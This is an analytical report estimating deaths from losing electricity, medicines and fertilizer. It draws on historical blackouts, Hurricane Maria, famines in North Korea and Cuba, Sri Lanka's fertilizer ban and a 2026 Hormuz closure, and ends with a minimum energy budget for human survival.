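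In hot weather, the danger comes from losing fans and air conditioning. When Hurricane Irma cut power in Florida in September 2017, mortality in the nursing homes that lost it was about 25% higher over the next seven days and 10% higher over 30 days, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise in deaths in the three days after a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* describes the effect of power loss on deaths in the Tokyo area as small, and finds no sign that a more severe outage made heat deadlier.

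The Texas figures allow a rough estimate of deaths in a winter without heating. The 158 hypothermia deaths equal 0.26 per 100,000 people per day. If 2 billion people faced that death rate for 100 days, about 0.5 million would die. Using Karlinsky's figure of 814 deaths instead gives 2.7 million. Many places have colder winters than Texas, but houses there hold heat better and more of them have wood stoves.

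### Competing death tolls for Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and caused the longest large blackout that researchers have studied in detail. The official death count stayed at 64 for months. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). By the end of the year, the households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. In 14% of them someone couldn't get medicines, and 10% had trouble with breathing equipment that needs power. The households attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or missing medical care.

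Three other studies used registered deaths. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) compared monthly totals with those for 2010–16. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) also adjusted for age, sex and local living standards, and made two estimates, one of which accounted for people leaving the island. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the deaths in the same months a year earlier.

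| Estimate | Period | Excess deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kishore and colleagues | 20 September to December 2017 | 4,645 (793–8,498) |
| Spagat and van Weezel | September and October 2017 | 910 (440–1,390) |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, ignoring departures after the storm | September 2017 to February 2018 | 1,191 (836–1,544) |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, allowing for departures | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) |
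| Cowan and colleagues | 13 September 2017 to March 2018 | 1,650 |

The household survey gave the highest figure, but it is far less reliable than the death registers because it is based on only 38 deaths after the storm. Each person in the sample represented about 350 islanders, so ten fewer reported deaths would have lowered the estimate by about 3,500.

The estimate of excess deaths is 1,191 without an adjustment for migration and 2,975 with one. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so allowing for departures lowered the expected deaths by 1,784, or about 12%, and raised the excess by the same number. A reduction that large implies that many old or sick people left. The survey found a median age of 25 among those who left, which suggests a smaller adjustment, but it missed households that had moved away entirely. The 2,975 also leaves out people who died after reaching the US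 mainland, according to the University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria*. The total was therefore probably between 1,200 and 3,500.

The causes of death are consistent with interrupted medical care. In Cowan and colleagues' data, deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose from 409 to 566, and deaths from diabetes rose from 1,766 to 1,966. Deaths from kidney failure and heart disease also increased, while cancer deaths fell slightly.

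The next table compares the four blackouts by deaths per day without power. The population is the number of people who lost power.

| Blackout | People (millions) | Days without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | 8 | About 1 | 90 | 1.1 |
| Spain, 2025 | 45 | 0.4 | 167 | 0.9 |
| Texas, 2021 | 12 | Up to 5 | 814 | 1.4 or more |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 | 84 | 1,191–2,975 | 0.4–1.1 |

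The rates are similar, partly by chance. If the 7.6 billion people who have electricity lost it and died at 0.4–1.4 per 100,000 a day, 0.9–3.2 million would die in a month and 11–39 million in a year. The rate might fall after the frailest people had died. It could be much higher, because in all these blackouts generators had fuel and factories elsewhere kept making drugs.

### The health aid cuts of 2025

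In January 2025, the United States stopped almost all its funding for health programmes in poorer countries. The drugs these programmes provided were still on sale, but many clinics could no longer buy them or pay staff to hand them out.

The large death tolls in news reports come from models. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* used six HIV models and projected 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths in 55 countries from 2025 to 2030 (range 1.6–6.6 million) if all US funding ended and nobody replaced it. *Aid cut, lives lost* (Cummins 2026) projected a 45% rise in maternal deaths among people who need humanitarian aid in six countries in West and Central Africa, or about 1,300 more than the 2,900 expected.

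The highest projection is 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million young children. *USA's exit from the WHO and freeze on USAID funds globally* quotes this figure from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, which compared 133 countries and territories that received different amounts from USAID, the main US aid agency. The latter study found that higher funding went with 15% lower mortality, and concluded that USAID had prevented 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, or 4.4 million a year. That seems too high, because countries that received a lot from USAID often received more from other donors too, and the study may credit USAID with some of the deaths that other donors prevented.

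Observed deaths are much harder to find. Most of the affected countries record too few of their deaths for researchers to measure an excess, as they did in Spain and Puerto Rico, so the documented deaths are individual cases. In April 2025, the charity Save the Children reported that at least eight people with cholera in South Sudan, five of them children, had died while walking to a distant clinic after the cuts closed nearer ones. The United States soon exempted much HIV treatment from the freeze, so the complete stop that had been modeled didn't happen.

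The HIV projection still helps estimate how many people would die if the supply of HIV drugs stopped completely. US programmes supported treatment for about 20 million people, and the projected 4.1 million deaths over six years are about a fifth of that number. If the same share of all 32 million people on HIV drugs died, there would be 6.6 million deaths in six years. Deaths would speed up as immune systems failed, and the total would reach perhaps 12 million after ten years.

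### Adding up the medical deaths

The largest group of deaths is the hardest to estimate, because it consists of people who aren't ill yet. Four rough figures give a total of about 14 million extra deaths a year once stocks have run out:

- Antibiotics: 8 million. Between 1937 and 1952, as sulfa drugs and penicillin came into use, US deaths from infectious disease fell by roughly 200 per 100,000 people a year. The same change worldwide would be 17 million deaths, and half of that allows for better living conditions and for places that use few antibiotics today.
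- Childbirth: 1 million. About 260,000 women now die each year from pregnancy or childbirth. Without caesareans, transfusions and antibiotics, about 1% of the world's 130 million births a year might kill the mother.
- Vaccines: 3 million, mostly young children. The effect would take years to build up, because people who have had their vaccines stay immune.
- Surgery: 2 million, mainly from injuries, appendicitis and blocked bowels. This is little more than a guess.

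If 2% of the 600 million people who take blood pressure drugs die each year, and stopping the drugs would raise their death rate by an eighth, then losing the drugs would add 1.5 million deaths a year.

The next table gives excess deaths in millions, counted from the day supplies stop. It leaves out cholera and other waterborne disease.

| Loss | First month | First year | First decade |
|---|---|---|---|
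| Ventilators and hospital oxygen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dialysis and transplant drugs | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | 0.5 | 7 | 12 |
| HIV drugs | Under 0.1 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Blood pressure drugs | 0.1 | 1 | 15 |
| Antibiotics, surgery, vaccines and care in childbirth | 0.7 | 8 | 130 |
| Heating and cooling | 0.2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 22 | 180 |

The first-year dialysis figure leaves out patients who would have died anyway. In Brazil, 16% of dialysis patients die each year, according to the *Brazilian Dialysis Survey 2023*. The decade column includes people who would have developed diabetes or kidney failure later. Its figure for blood pressure drugs is probably too high, because many older patients would have died of something else within ten years.

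The first-year total falls within the 11–39 million deaths that real blackouts imply. The first-month total is higher than the blackout figure, mainly because most dialysis patients in those blackouts could still get treatment somewhere.

Many of these people would die of hunger anyway if farming failed too. The earlier estimate was that a 60% food shortfall would kill 48–60% of people. If hunger killed half of humanity, including half of these people, the loss of medicines and electricity would add only half of each total to the final toll: 2.5 million from the first month, 11 million from the first year and 90 million from the decade. By the end of the first month, though, all 5 million deaths would be additional, because hardly anyone would have starved yet.

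The overlap with hunger deaths would differ between groups. Dialysis patients mostly live in rich countries, which have more animal feed that people could eat, so fewer than half of them might otherwise starve. Old and sick people elsewhere would be more likely than average to die of hunger. The hunger estimates also include some deaths from infection, and such deaths make up much of the decade total, so the addition over ten years is probably closer to 50 million than to 90 million.

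## Testing the estimates against countries that lost fertilizer or fuel

When countries lost fertilizer or fuel, their harvests fell by roughly as much as the earlier estimates predict. Most avoided mass deaths because they still got food and other supplies from abroad. Of the five cases in the table, only North Korea had a famine.

| Case | Inputs lost | Speed | Fall in harvest | Excess deaths | Help from outside |
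|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1990s | Most imported fuel, most fertilizer | A few years | 20–40% of grain | Probably 1–5% of the population | Food aid from 1995 |
| Cuba, 1990s | Half of imported oil, three-quarters of imported fertilizer | Three years | About half of sugar, more than half of rice | Under 0.1% a year | Food imports, tourism, money from relatives |
| Sri Lanka, 2021–22 | Synthetic fertilizer and pesticides | Almost at once | 37% of rice in the main season | No famine deaths documented | Rice imports, foreign credit |
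| Europe, 2022 | More than 70% of ammonia capacity shut or cut back | Months | No clear fall | None documented | Imported ammonia and gas |
| World, 2026 | Urea equal to 8% of the nitrogen farmers use | Days | 1.7% of cereals | None measured so far | Other exporters |

### North Korea in the 1990s

North Korea had about 2 million hectares of cropland for 21 to 22 million people, or less than a tenth of a hectare each. To feed itself, it fertilized rice and maize heavily and watered them with electric pumps. The Soviet Union supplied oil and other goods cheaply and on credit until about 1990, then began to demand payment in hard currency at world prices. By 1993, imports from Russia had fallen by around 90%.

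The shortages reinforced each other. North Korea made its own ammonia from coal, but the mines lacked power and spare parts, the fertilizer plants lacked coal, and the railways struggled to move what the plants still produced. By the later 1990s, farmers probably had a quarter or less of the fertilizer they had used a decade earlier, and many tractors stood idle. Floods in 1995 and 1996 destroyed crops and grain stores, and drought followed in 1997.

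South Korean estimates suggest that North Korea's grain harvest fell from about 4.5 Mt a year around 1990 to 3.5 Mt in 1995–97, a drop of a little over 20%. United Nations missions found less than 3 Mt in both 1996 and 1997, which would make the drop nearly 40%. The yield model described earlier predicts losses of 35% for rice and 48% for maize without any inputs. The model is roughly consistent with the North Korean figures, but this is only a loose test because the country kept some inputs and also had terrible weather.

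Estimates of the deaths differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Estimate | Method | Excess deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean government (2001) | Official figures for 1995–98 | 220,000 | 1% |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) | Comparison of the 1993 and 2008 censuses | 240,000–420,000 | 1–2% |
| Goodkind and West (2001) | Demographic models using official death rates and child malnutrition | 600,000–1 million | 3–5% |
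| Good Friends, a South Korean charity | Interviews with refugees in China | 3–3.5 million | 14–16% |

The highest figures generalise from refugees. For *Mortality in North Korean migrant households* (1999), Robinson and colleagues interviewed 440 migrants in China and found 42.8 deaths per 1,000 household members a year in 1995–97, compared with 5.5 per 1,000 people in the 1993 census. If that rate had applied to the whole country for three years, about 2.4 million more people than normal would have died. But most of the migrants came from the north-east, which suffered most, and households where people were dying had more reason to flee. The census estimates avoid this problem but depend on a government that had reasons to hide deaths. The true total could therefore be well above 420,000, though several million deaths would be hard to reconcile with the number of people counted in 2008.

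Hunger was worst in the industrial cities of North Korea's north-east. About three-fifths of the country's population depended on state grain rations, which largely stopped in the north-east in 1994 and 1995, while farmers held back part of their crop. The factories had closed too, so workers had little to trade for food. This roughly fits Amartya Sen's argument that people can starve because they lose the means to get food, even when the country has enough.

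Food aid began in 1995 and reached around a million tonnes in some later years, though the government bought less grain abroad as aid arrived. If harvests, imports and aid together left the country 10–20% short in each of the three worst years, which is a guess, the missing food would add up to 30–60% of one year's needs. Deaths of 1–5% of the population would then mean 0.02–0.17 deaths per missing ration, which is nearer to the Dutch famine (0.05) than to Leningrad (0.6). People also ate food from private plots, forests and smuggling that was not in the statistics, so the real shortage may have been smaller and the ratio higher.

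### Why Cuba avoided famine

Cuba also lost Soviet support. It had sold sugar to the Soviets at several times the world price and received oil in return. Between 1989 and 1992, its oil imports fell by about half and its fertilizer imports by more than three-quarters. The sugar harvest fell from about 8 million tonnes in 1989 to just over 4 million in 1993.

The best-known study of the consequences, *Impact of energy intake, physical activity, and population-wide weight loss* (Franco and colleagues, 2007), reports that the food supply fell 36%, from 2,899 kcal per person per day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. With little fuel for buses, people walked and cycled, and the share of adults who were physically active rose from 30% to 67%. Obesity fell from 14% to 7%. In 1997–2002, deaths from diabetes fell by 51%, from coronary heart disease by 35%, from stroke by 20% and from all causes by 18%.

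Those declines came several years after the worst shortages, when people were eating more again, and better medical care or earlier trends may explain some of them, so they don't show that hunger was good for Cubans. Franco and colleagues found that the shortages brought a modest rise in deaths among old people and an epidemic of nerve damage. More than 50,000 people developed the condition, which doctors linked mainly to a lack of B vitamins. Other figures suggest that the death rate among people over 65 rose by about 15% between 1989 and 1993, from 48 to 56 per 1,000. With roughly a million Cubans of that age, this comes to 7,000 or 8,000 extra deaths in 1993, or 0.07% of the population.

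The earlier sharing formula would have predicted few deaths if Cubans shared their food, because their supply of 1,863 kcal was well above the 1,500 kcal at which the formula starts to predict deaths. That supply was 89% of the 2,100 kcal ration used in relief planning, so if the food had gone to the highest bidders in full rations, 11% of Cubans would have had none.

Rationing therefore mattered a great deal. Every household had a ration book, and schools and workplaces served meals. But Cuba also started with advantages that no policy could have given North Korea:

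- Land. Cuba had roughly a third of a hectare of cropland per person, more than three times as much as North Korea, and much of it grew sugar for export. Some of that land could grow food instead.
- Climate. Cubans can plant vegetables and root crops all year and need no heating. North Korea has one main growing season and hard winters.
- A higher starting point. A country that begins with 2,900 kcal per person can lose a quarter of its food before the average person goes short.
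- Foreign money. Tourists and relatives abroad brought in dollars, which Cuba legalised in 1993, and the country kept importing a large part of its food.

The Cuban government also let people adapt. It turned many state farms into cooperatives in 1993, reopened farmers' markets in 1994 and more than doubled the number of working oxen. North Korea restricted movement and private trade and waited until 1995 to ask publicly for help. It is hard to say how much policy contributed to the difference in deaths, since Cuba had the easier problem.

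### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

Sri Lanka offers the cleanest test of the earlier estimate that a first harvest without synthetic nitrogen would fall by 25–40%. In late April 2021, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on importing synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, and it took effect in early May. The government gave health as its main reason, but it was also running out of foreign currency. Farmers had no time to establish legumes or build up manure supplies, and imported organic fertilizer arrived late or failed inspection.

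Sri Lanka's mid-2021 rice harvest held up, since much of the crop had received fertilizer from existing stocks. The main crop, sown in October and November and harvested in early 2022, fell by 37%, from 3.1 Mt of unmilled rice a year earlier to 1.9 Mt. Farmers had sown nearly as much land, so most of the fall came from lower yields. Tea output fell by about 16%, from 299,000 tonnes in 2021 to 251,000 in 2022. Tea bushes live for decades and store nutrients in their wood and roots, which may explain the smaller drop.

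The government began easing the ban in October and lifted it in November, too late for much of the rice crop. Retail rice prices roughly doubled between mid-2021 and mid-2022, though the collapse of the currency in March 2022 caused part of the increase. Protests over shortages of food, fuel and medicine forced Rajapaksa from office in July.

A 37% fall is near the top of the predicted range. It probably overstates the effect of losing nitrogen fertilizer, because farmers had also lost weedkillers and other fertilizers, although some had leftover urea. Even so, it is evidence against lowering the global estimate to the 13% loss that Tian and colleagues measured for wheat on heavily fertilized soil.

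In 2022, Sri Lanka harvested about 1.8 Mt less unmilled rice than in 2021, or 1.2 Mt after milling. It imported nearly 0.8 Mt of rice, which replaced about two-thirds of the loss. Many families skipped meals, but nobody has documented mass deaths from hunger.

### The gas price shock of 2022

European ammonia plants lost their cheap gas when Russia reduced deliveries before and after it invaded Ukraine. Making a tonne of ammonia takes about 10 MWh of gas, which costs €200 at €20 per MWh, the normal price before 2021. In August 2022 the price briefly reached €300 per MWh. The gas for a tonne of ammonia then cost €3,000, far more than the ammonia could be sold for.

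By late August, producers had shut or cut back more than 70% of Europe's ammonia capacity, according to their trade association. Yara reduced its European ammonia output to about 35% of capacity. CF Industries stopped making ammonia at Billingham in England, and Grupa Azoty and Anwil halted plants in Poland. BASF later permanently closed one of its two ammonia plants in Ludwigshafen. Production has never fully recovered. Grain Farmers of Ontario's *Fertilizer Report March 2026* (2026) puts European nitrogen output at 75% of normal because of gas costs.

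Before the 2022 season, the price-reporting firm Argus warned that farmers would not have enough nitrogen in spring. World fertilizer shipments fell by 8% in the first nine months of 2022, according to DT Next's *Fertiliser exports could fall 16% annually on supply-side disruptions*. But average crop yields worldwide did not decline after fertilizer prices spiked, according to IFPRI's *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*. European factories made fertilizer from imported ammonia, and high grain prices helped farmers pay for it.

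African farmers had less money, and fertilizer use on the continent fell by 25% in 2022. They apply only about 18 kg per hectare, so the drop hardly shows in world harvests, even though each missing kilogram may have reduced the grain harvest more there than in Europe.

### How much supply the 2026 Hormuz closure removed

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far. Published figures for the share of trade at risk differ because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reports S&P Global's figures for the share of trade that normally passes through the strait. IFPRI counts exports from the Gulf countries in 2023–25. Fertilizer Daily (2026) quotes North Dakota State University's figures for the share of seaborne trade.

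| Estimate | Urea | Ammonia | Sulfur |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, trade through the strait | 29% | About 21% | Nearly half |
| IFPRI, exports from Gulf countries | 36% | 29% | Close to 50% |
| North Dakota State University, seaborne trade | 43% | More than a quarter | 44% |

Iran makes the urea share particularly uncertain. Official statistics record almost no Iranian exports because of sanctions, but the fertilizer industry's association believes that Iran is the Gulf's largest urea exporter.

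These are shares of trade, and most countries make much of their own fertilizer. The OPEC Fund's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* estimates that the closure blocked about 21 Mt a year of urea export capacity. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so this is about 9.7 Mt of nitrogen, or 8% of the 118 Mt that farmers use a year. Lost ammonia exports and lost gas for fertilizer plants in India and Pakistan raise the total somewhat.

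Gulf exports stayed low for most of the year. Shipments picked up in June after an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Maritime Logistics Professional, *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026), but by mid-July the two countries were fighting over the Strait of Hormuz again (Schandert, *WTO highlights vulnerability of Brazil and other fertilizer importers*, 2026). In September, the Middle East exported 994,000 tonnes of fertilizer, 71% less than the 3.41 million tonnes of a year earlier, according to the data firm Kpler, quoted in EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026). Some ships turn off their tracking signals in the strait, so ship counts may miss part of the traffic.

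Estimates of the fall in world trade vary more. FAO figures in Dawn's *Global fertiliser trade down 30pc this year amid Mideast war* (2026) show 41 Mt of fertilizer traded in the first four months of 2026, down from 58 Mt. The closure covered only two of those months and disrupted at most 3 Mt a month, according to S&P Global's *FAO warns of crop yield losses from delayed fertilizer applications* (2026), so it can explain at most 6 Mt of the 17 Mt drop. Export limits in other countries, and perhaps late customs reports, must account for the rest.

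IFPRI researchers found a much smaller fall of 9% in world nitrogen exports for January to June, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. From March to June, the Gulf would normally have shipped about 3.2 Mt of nitrogen as urea. China exported about 0.9 Mt more nitrogen than in the first half of 2025, and the United States about 0.45 Mt more. That leaves a gap of about 1.9 Mt, or 8% of the roughly 23 Mt of nitrogen that the world exports in half a year.

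### Prices and the 2026 harvest

Urea prices climbed above $850 a tonne in April, 80% higher than in February, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. That implies a February price of about $470. The World Bank says fertilizer prices overall rose less than in 2021 and 2022 because farmers in the northern hemisphere had already bought much of their supply, gas prices rose less, and some Gulf exports went overland to ports outside the strait.

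IFDC (2026) reports that the main Middle East urea price had halved from its April peak to $450 by the end of July, then fell by another $35 as China approved some exports. Fertilizer Daily (2026) gives a price of $409 for early September. Urea was therefore cheaper than before the closure, even though little of it was leaving the Gulf.

Phosphate prices stayed near their record because Gulf sulfur had no comparable replacement. Sulfur normally makes up 10–20% of the cost of producing the main phosphate fertilizers, but by August it made up about 65%. Russia worsened the shortage by refusing to let Kazakhstan export sulfur across its territory. Potash, which comes mostly from Canada, Russia and Belarus, stayed at around $350 a tonne.

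FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast in November that the 2026 cereal harvest would be 2,999 Mt, the second-largest on record after 2025. On 4 December, FAO (2026) raised the forecast to 3,000 Mt, 1.7% below the previous year. In November, the FAO expected harvests of all the major cereals to fall, wheat most of all. It forecast a 2.5% fall in rice, which it attributed largely to poor margins for growers and to El Niño, a Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall.

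The industry forecast quoted at the start was that world nitrogen use would fall by no more than 4%, even after a twelve-month war. If losing all synthetic nitrogen cuts the first harvest by a third, and smaller losses have proportional effects, a 4% loss cuts it by 1.3%. The harvest actually fell by 1.7%, but this match means little because the 2025 harvest had been unusually good, up 6.1% in a single year, and ordinary weather changes world output by more than the predicted effect. The result rules out a very large effect from a small loss of fertilizer, but doesn't show much else.

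### The buffers, and the 2027 crop

About 1.8 billion people eat food that depends on imported fertilizer or gas, according to the earlier estimate. The closure still caused no worldwide food shortage in 2026, partly because there were other exporters. China, for example, makes 70–80% of its ammonia with coal, so it could keep producing without Gulf gas.

Grain stocks were another. World cereal stocks had grown by an estimated 9.5% after the record 2025 harvest, according to Zawya. The FAO's November brief forecasts that they will grow by a further 1.8% by the end of the 2026/27 seasons, to 32.4% of a year's use, or almost four months' supply. Much of the increase is wheat that Russia and Ukraine have had trouble exporting, so it does little to help importing countries for now. World wheat trade is set to fall by 8.6%.

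The timing of the closure also hid some of the damage. Northern farmers had sown their winter wheat months earlier and had already bought much of their spring fertilizer. In a November report, FAO (2026) compared fertilizer costs with crop prices for four major crops and found that fertilizer was least affordable later, between April and June. In 2022, by contrast, grain prices had risen along with fertilizer prices.

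Any larger effect would therefore appear in 2027. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026) warned in August that farmers were already making the decisions that would determine that year's harvest. By December, the FAO reported that high costs were discouraging major wheat producers outside South Asia from planting more, that South African maize plantings could shrink by about 10%, and that prospects in Argentina were good. A strong El Niño is also developing, so a poor 2027 harvest would not by itself prove that fertilizer shortages caused it.

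### Why these cases reveal little about a total loss

In every case, farms and factories elsewhere kept working. North Korea received grain from countries with full harvests, Sri Lanka bought rice from its neighbours, and Chinese and American nitrogen replaced part of the Gulf's urea. Farmers could buy fertilizer again once their governments changed course or prices fell. If every ammonia plant stopped, no country could supply the others.

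Small fertilizer losses also reduce the harvest less per tonne of missing fertilizer than large ones, because farmers first give up the fertilizer that adds least to the crop. The table compares a harvest loss proportional to the missing nitrogen with a simple curve of diminishing returns, in which the harvest falls by one-third of the square of the missing share. Both assume that losing all synthetic nitrogen would reduce the harvest by a third.

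| Synthetic nitrogen lost | Harvest lost, in proportion | Harvest lost, with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| 8% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 100% | 33% | 33% |

On the curve, an 8% cut in fertilizer reduces the harvest by 0.2%, but a total cut reduces it by 33%. Scaling up the first figure would predict a loss of less than 3%. Real farming probably lies between the two columns, since many farmers in Africa and parts of Asia use too little fertilizer to spare any.

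Sri Lanka's ban is the most useful case for judging the effect on harvests, because its farmers lost nearly all of an input at once. Cuba and North Korea are better evidence of how a population copes with less food, but only when the shortage is moderate and some help arrives. Their low death rates don't justify lowering the earlier estimate that a 60% food shortfall lasting more than a year would kill 48–60% of people.

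A 60% fall in the cereal harvest would remove 1,800 Mt a year. World stocks of about 960 Mt would fill that gap for only a little over six months, even if governments released all of them and had the fuel to move them.

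## How much energy and industry human survival requires

Keeping everyone alive would take very roughly 40 exajoules of energy a year, a little under a tenth of what the world uses now. Most people could therefore survive a very large cut in energy supply if the rest went to farms, kitchens, waterworks and hospitals. Industry would be harder to cut, because the factories that serve these needs depend on many other factories.

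An exajoule (EJ) is a billion gigajoules (GJ), equal to 278 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity or the energy in about 24 million tonnes of oil. World energy supply passed 600 EJ in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That total counts fuels before power stations and refineries convert them. Final energy, the part that reaches users, is about 440 EJ. The shares below are of final energy unless stated otherwise.

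### Ammonia's share of world energy

Published estimates of the energy used to produce ammonia range from 1 to 2% of the world total. The IEA estimates that producing about 183 Mt takes 8.6 EJ, or 2% of final energy. *Wheat in 2025* (Shewry, 2025) gives 1% of global energy consumption. Measuring against total energy supply instead of final energy could explain much of the gap, since 8.6 EJ is 1.4% of total supply. The 70% of ammonia that becomes fertilizer takes 6 EJ, or 1% of total supply.

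Even the 8.6 EJ used to make all ammonia is less than the growth in world energy supply in 2025, which was 10 EJ according to Carbon Brief's *How clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*. Ammonia plants could also use less energy. They average 41 GJ per tonne of ammonia, while the best gas-based plants need 28 GJ and the best coal-based plants need 36 GJ.

### A budget for eight billion people

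The budget below covers 8.3 billion people and keeps farm inputs at their present level. This is more than survival requires, because people could eat much of the harvest now fed to animals. The figures for phosphate, potash and pesticides, for hospitals and for heating are little more than guesses.

| Need | EJ a year | Share of final energy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer | 6.7 | 1.5% | 6 EJ for ammonia, plus a tenth of the total for turning it into urea and other products |
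| Phosphate, potash and pesticides | 1.5 | 0.3% | Typical energy use per tonne |
| Tractors, harvesters and other farm fuel | 3.4 | 0.8% | 111 Mt of oil equivalent, minus diesel for irrigation |
| Irrigation pumps | 1.9 | 0.4% | Present use |
| Moving and milling food | 2 | 0.5% | A grain ration travels 300 km by truck, and some also crosses an ocean |
| Cooking | 13 | 3.0% | Gas stoves that deliver 55% of their heat to the pot |
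| Water and sewage | 2 | 0.5% | 200 litres per person per day |
| Drugs and hospitals | 3 | 0.7% | 25 million hospital beds at 100 GJ each, plus drug factories |
| Heating | 4 | 0.9% | 1 kW for each household of four, for 100 days, for 2 billion people |
| Total | 37.5 | 8.5% | |

The first four rows, which cover farming, add up to 13.5 EJ. As a rough check, *Global energy use and carbon emissions from irrigated agriculture* (Qin, Duan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that irrigation uses 1.9 EJ, or 15% of the energy used in agricultural operations, which implies a total of 12.6 EJ. Groundwater pumps account for 89% of irrigation energy. Replacing every diesel pump with an electric one would halve the energy needed.

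Cooking is the largest item, and the estimate depends heavily on the type of stove. Open fires that burn 1 kg of wood per person per day would use 49 EJ, more than the whole budget. Burning wood would save fossil fuel but require cutting down many trees.

Water takes much less energy. Treating and pumping 200 litres a day for everyone needs about 300 TWh (1.1 EJ) a year, and sewage treatment might need nearly as much again. Disinfecting all that water would take about 1.2 Mt of chlorine a year, and making the chlorine would take roughly 0.01 EJ of electricity. Dialysis for the 3.5 million people who now rely on it would need another 0.01–0.03 EJ, which, like the energy for chlorine, is too little to show up in world energy statistics.

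The total could easily be 25 or 60 EJ. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high because, as *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) notes, budgets of this kind tend to leave out essential goods and parts of supply chains. This one leaves out the energy needed to replace tractors, pipes, power lines and roads. If replacing them took as much energy as running the systems, the total would be 75 EJ, or 17% of final energy.

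The budget also assumes that everyone gets exactly what they need. If the poorest people received only half the average, supply would have to double for them to have enough. *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* makes a similar point about a more comfortable standard of living. With both allowances, survival would take 150 EJ, or about a third of present use.

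### Why estimates for the food system and a decent life are higher

In 2011, FAO estimated that the world's food system used about 95 EJ a year, or 30% of final energy. The food rows in the budget, from fertilizer to cooking, add up to 28.5 EJ. FAO's figure is more than three times as high because it is based on how people actually eat, so it includes food processing and packaging, refrigerated trucks, supermarkets, household fridges, fishing and livestock. More than 70% of the energy is used after food leaves the farm. People could do without much of this if they lived mainly on dry grain and beans, though their diet would be dull and more fresh food would rot.

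Estimates of the energy needed for a decent life cover much more than food. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues listed material needs that included adequate housing, comfortable indoor temperatures, fridges, hot water, washing machines, clothes, schools, phones, computers and transport. They then multiplied each need by the energy it takes to meet it with the most efficient technology available. They concluded that everyone alive in 2050 could live this way with over 60% less final energy than the world uses today.

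The University of Leeds' *Decent living for all does not have to cost the Earth* reports that non-fossil sources provide 17% of today's final energy, nearly half of what its scenario of decent living for all in 2050 would require. The scenario would therefore require about 35% of today's use, or roughly 150 EJ, which is 15 GJ each for some 10 billion people.

| Standard of living | Final energy per person (GJ a year) |
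|---|---|
| Survival budget | 4.5 |
| Survival budget, doubled for upkeep | 9 |
| Decent living in India, Brazil and South Africa (Rao and colleagues, 2019) | 12–24 |
| Decent living for everyone in 2050 (Millward-Hopkins and colleagues) | 15 |
| "Basic needs and much more" (Goldemberg and colleagues, 1985) | 30 |
| World average today | 53 |

Later studies put the energy needed for decent living at about 10–30 GJ, according to *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland*. A newer estimate, reported in Sun-Connect's *Is fighting poverty compatible with fighting climate change*, is that building the missing homes, roads and other infrastructure by 2040 would take about 290 EJ in total, half of it for housing and a quarter for transport. After that, transport would use the most energy each year, and nutrition would use less than health or shelter. Survival takes less energy than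 decent living mainly because it leaves out most of the travel and building.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also cite an estimate that Stone Age foragers used about 5 GJ each a year, including the energy in their food. The survival budget is close to that figure but excludes food. Adding the 3.2 GJ a year in a diet of 2,100 kcal a day would raise it to nearly 8 GJ. Foraging could support less than 1% of today's population.

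### Why a small energy share needs a large industry

The energy budget makes survival look easier than it is. An ammonia plant gets only 2 or 3% of its energy as electricity, but without that electricity its pumps and controls stop, and so does the plant. It also needs things that hardly appear in an energy account:

- Heat-resistant steel. Gas and steam react inside nickel-chromium tubes at 800–900°C, and operators typically replace the tubes after about ten years.
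- Catalysts. The process uses several, made from metals such as nickel, iron, copper and zinc. Some last for 15 years or more and others for only three to five.
- Large compressors and pressure vessels. Few companies make them, and delivery can take more than a year.
- Control systems. Sensors, valves and computers keep hot, explosive gas at the right pressure.
- Trained people. Operators need years of experience to start up a plant safely or diagnose a fault.

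Suppose a plant relies on 50 kinds of parts, and each has a 99% chance of remaining available through the year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 50 remain available is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. Spare stocks, substitutes and parts taken from closed plants improve the odds. Output would therefore probably decline over several years instead of stopping at once. The decline might be slower in China, where the average plant is 12 years old, than in Europe, where the average is about 40. The IEA estimates that plants can last up to 50 years, but that assumes regular repairs.

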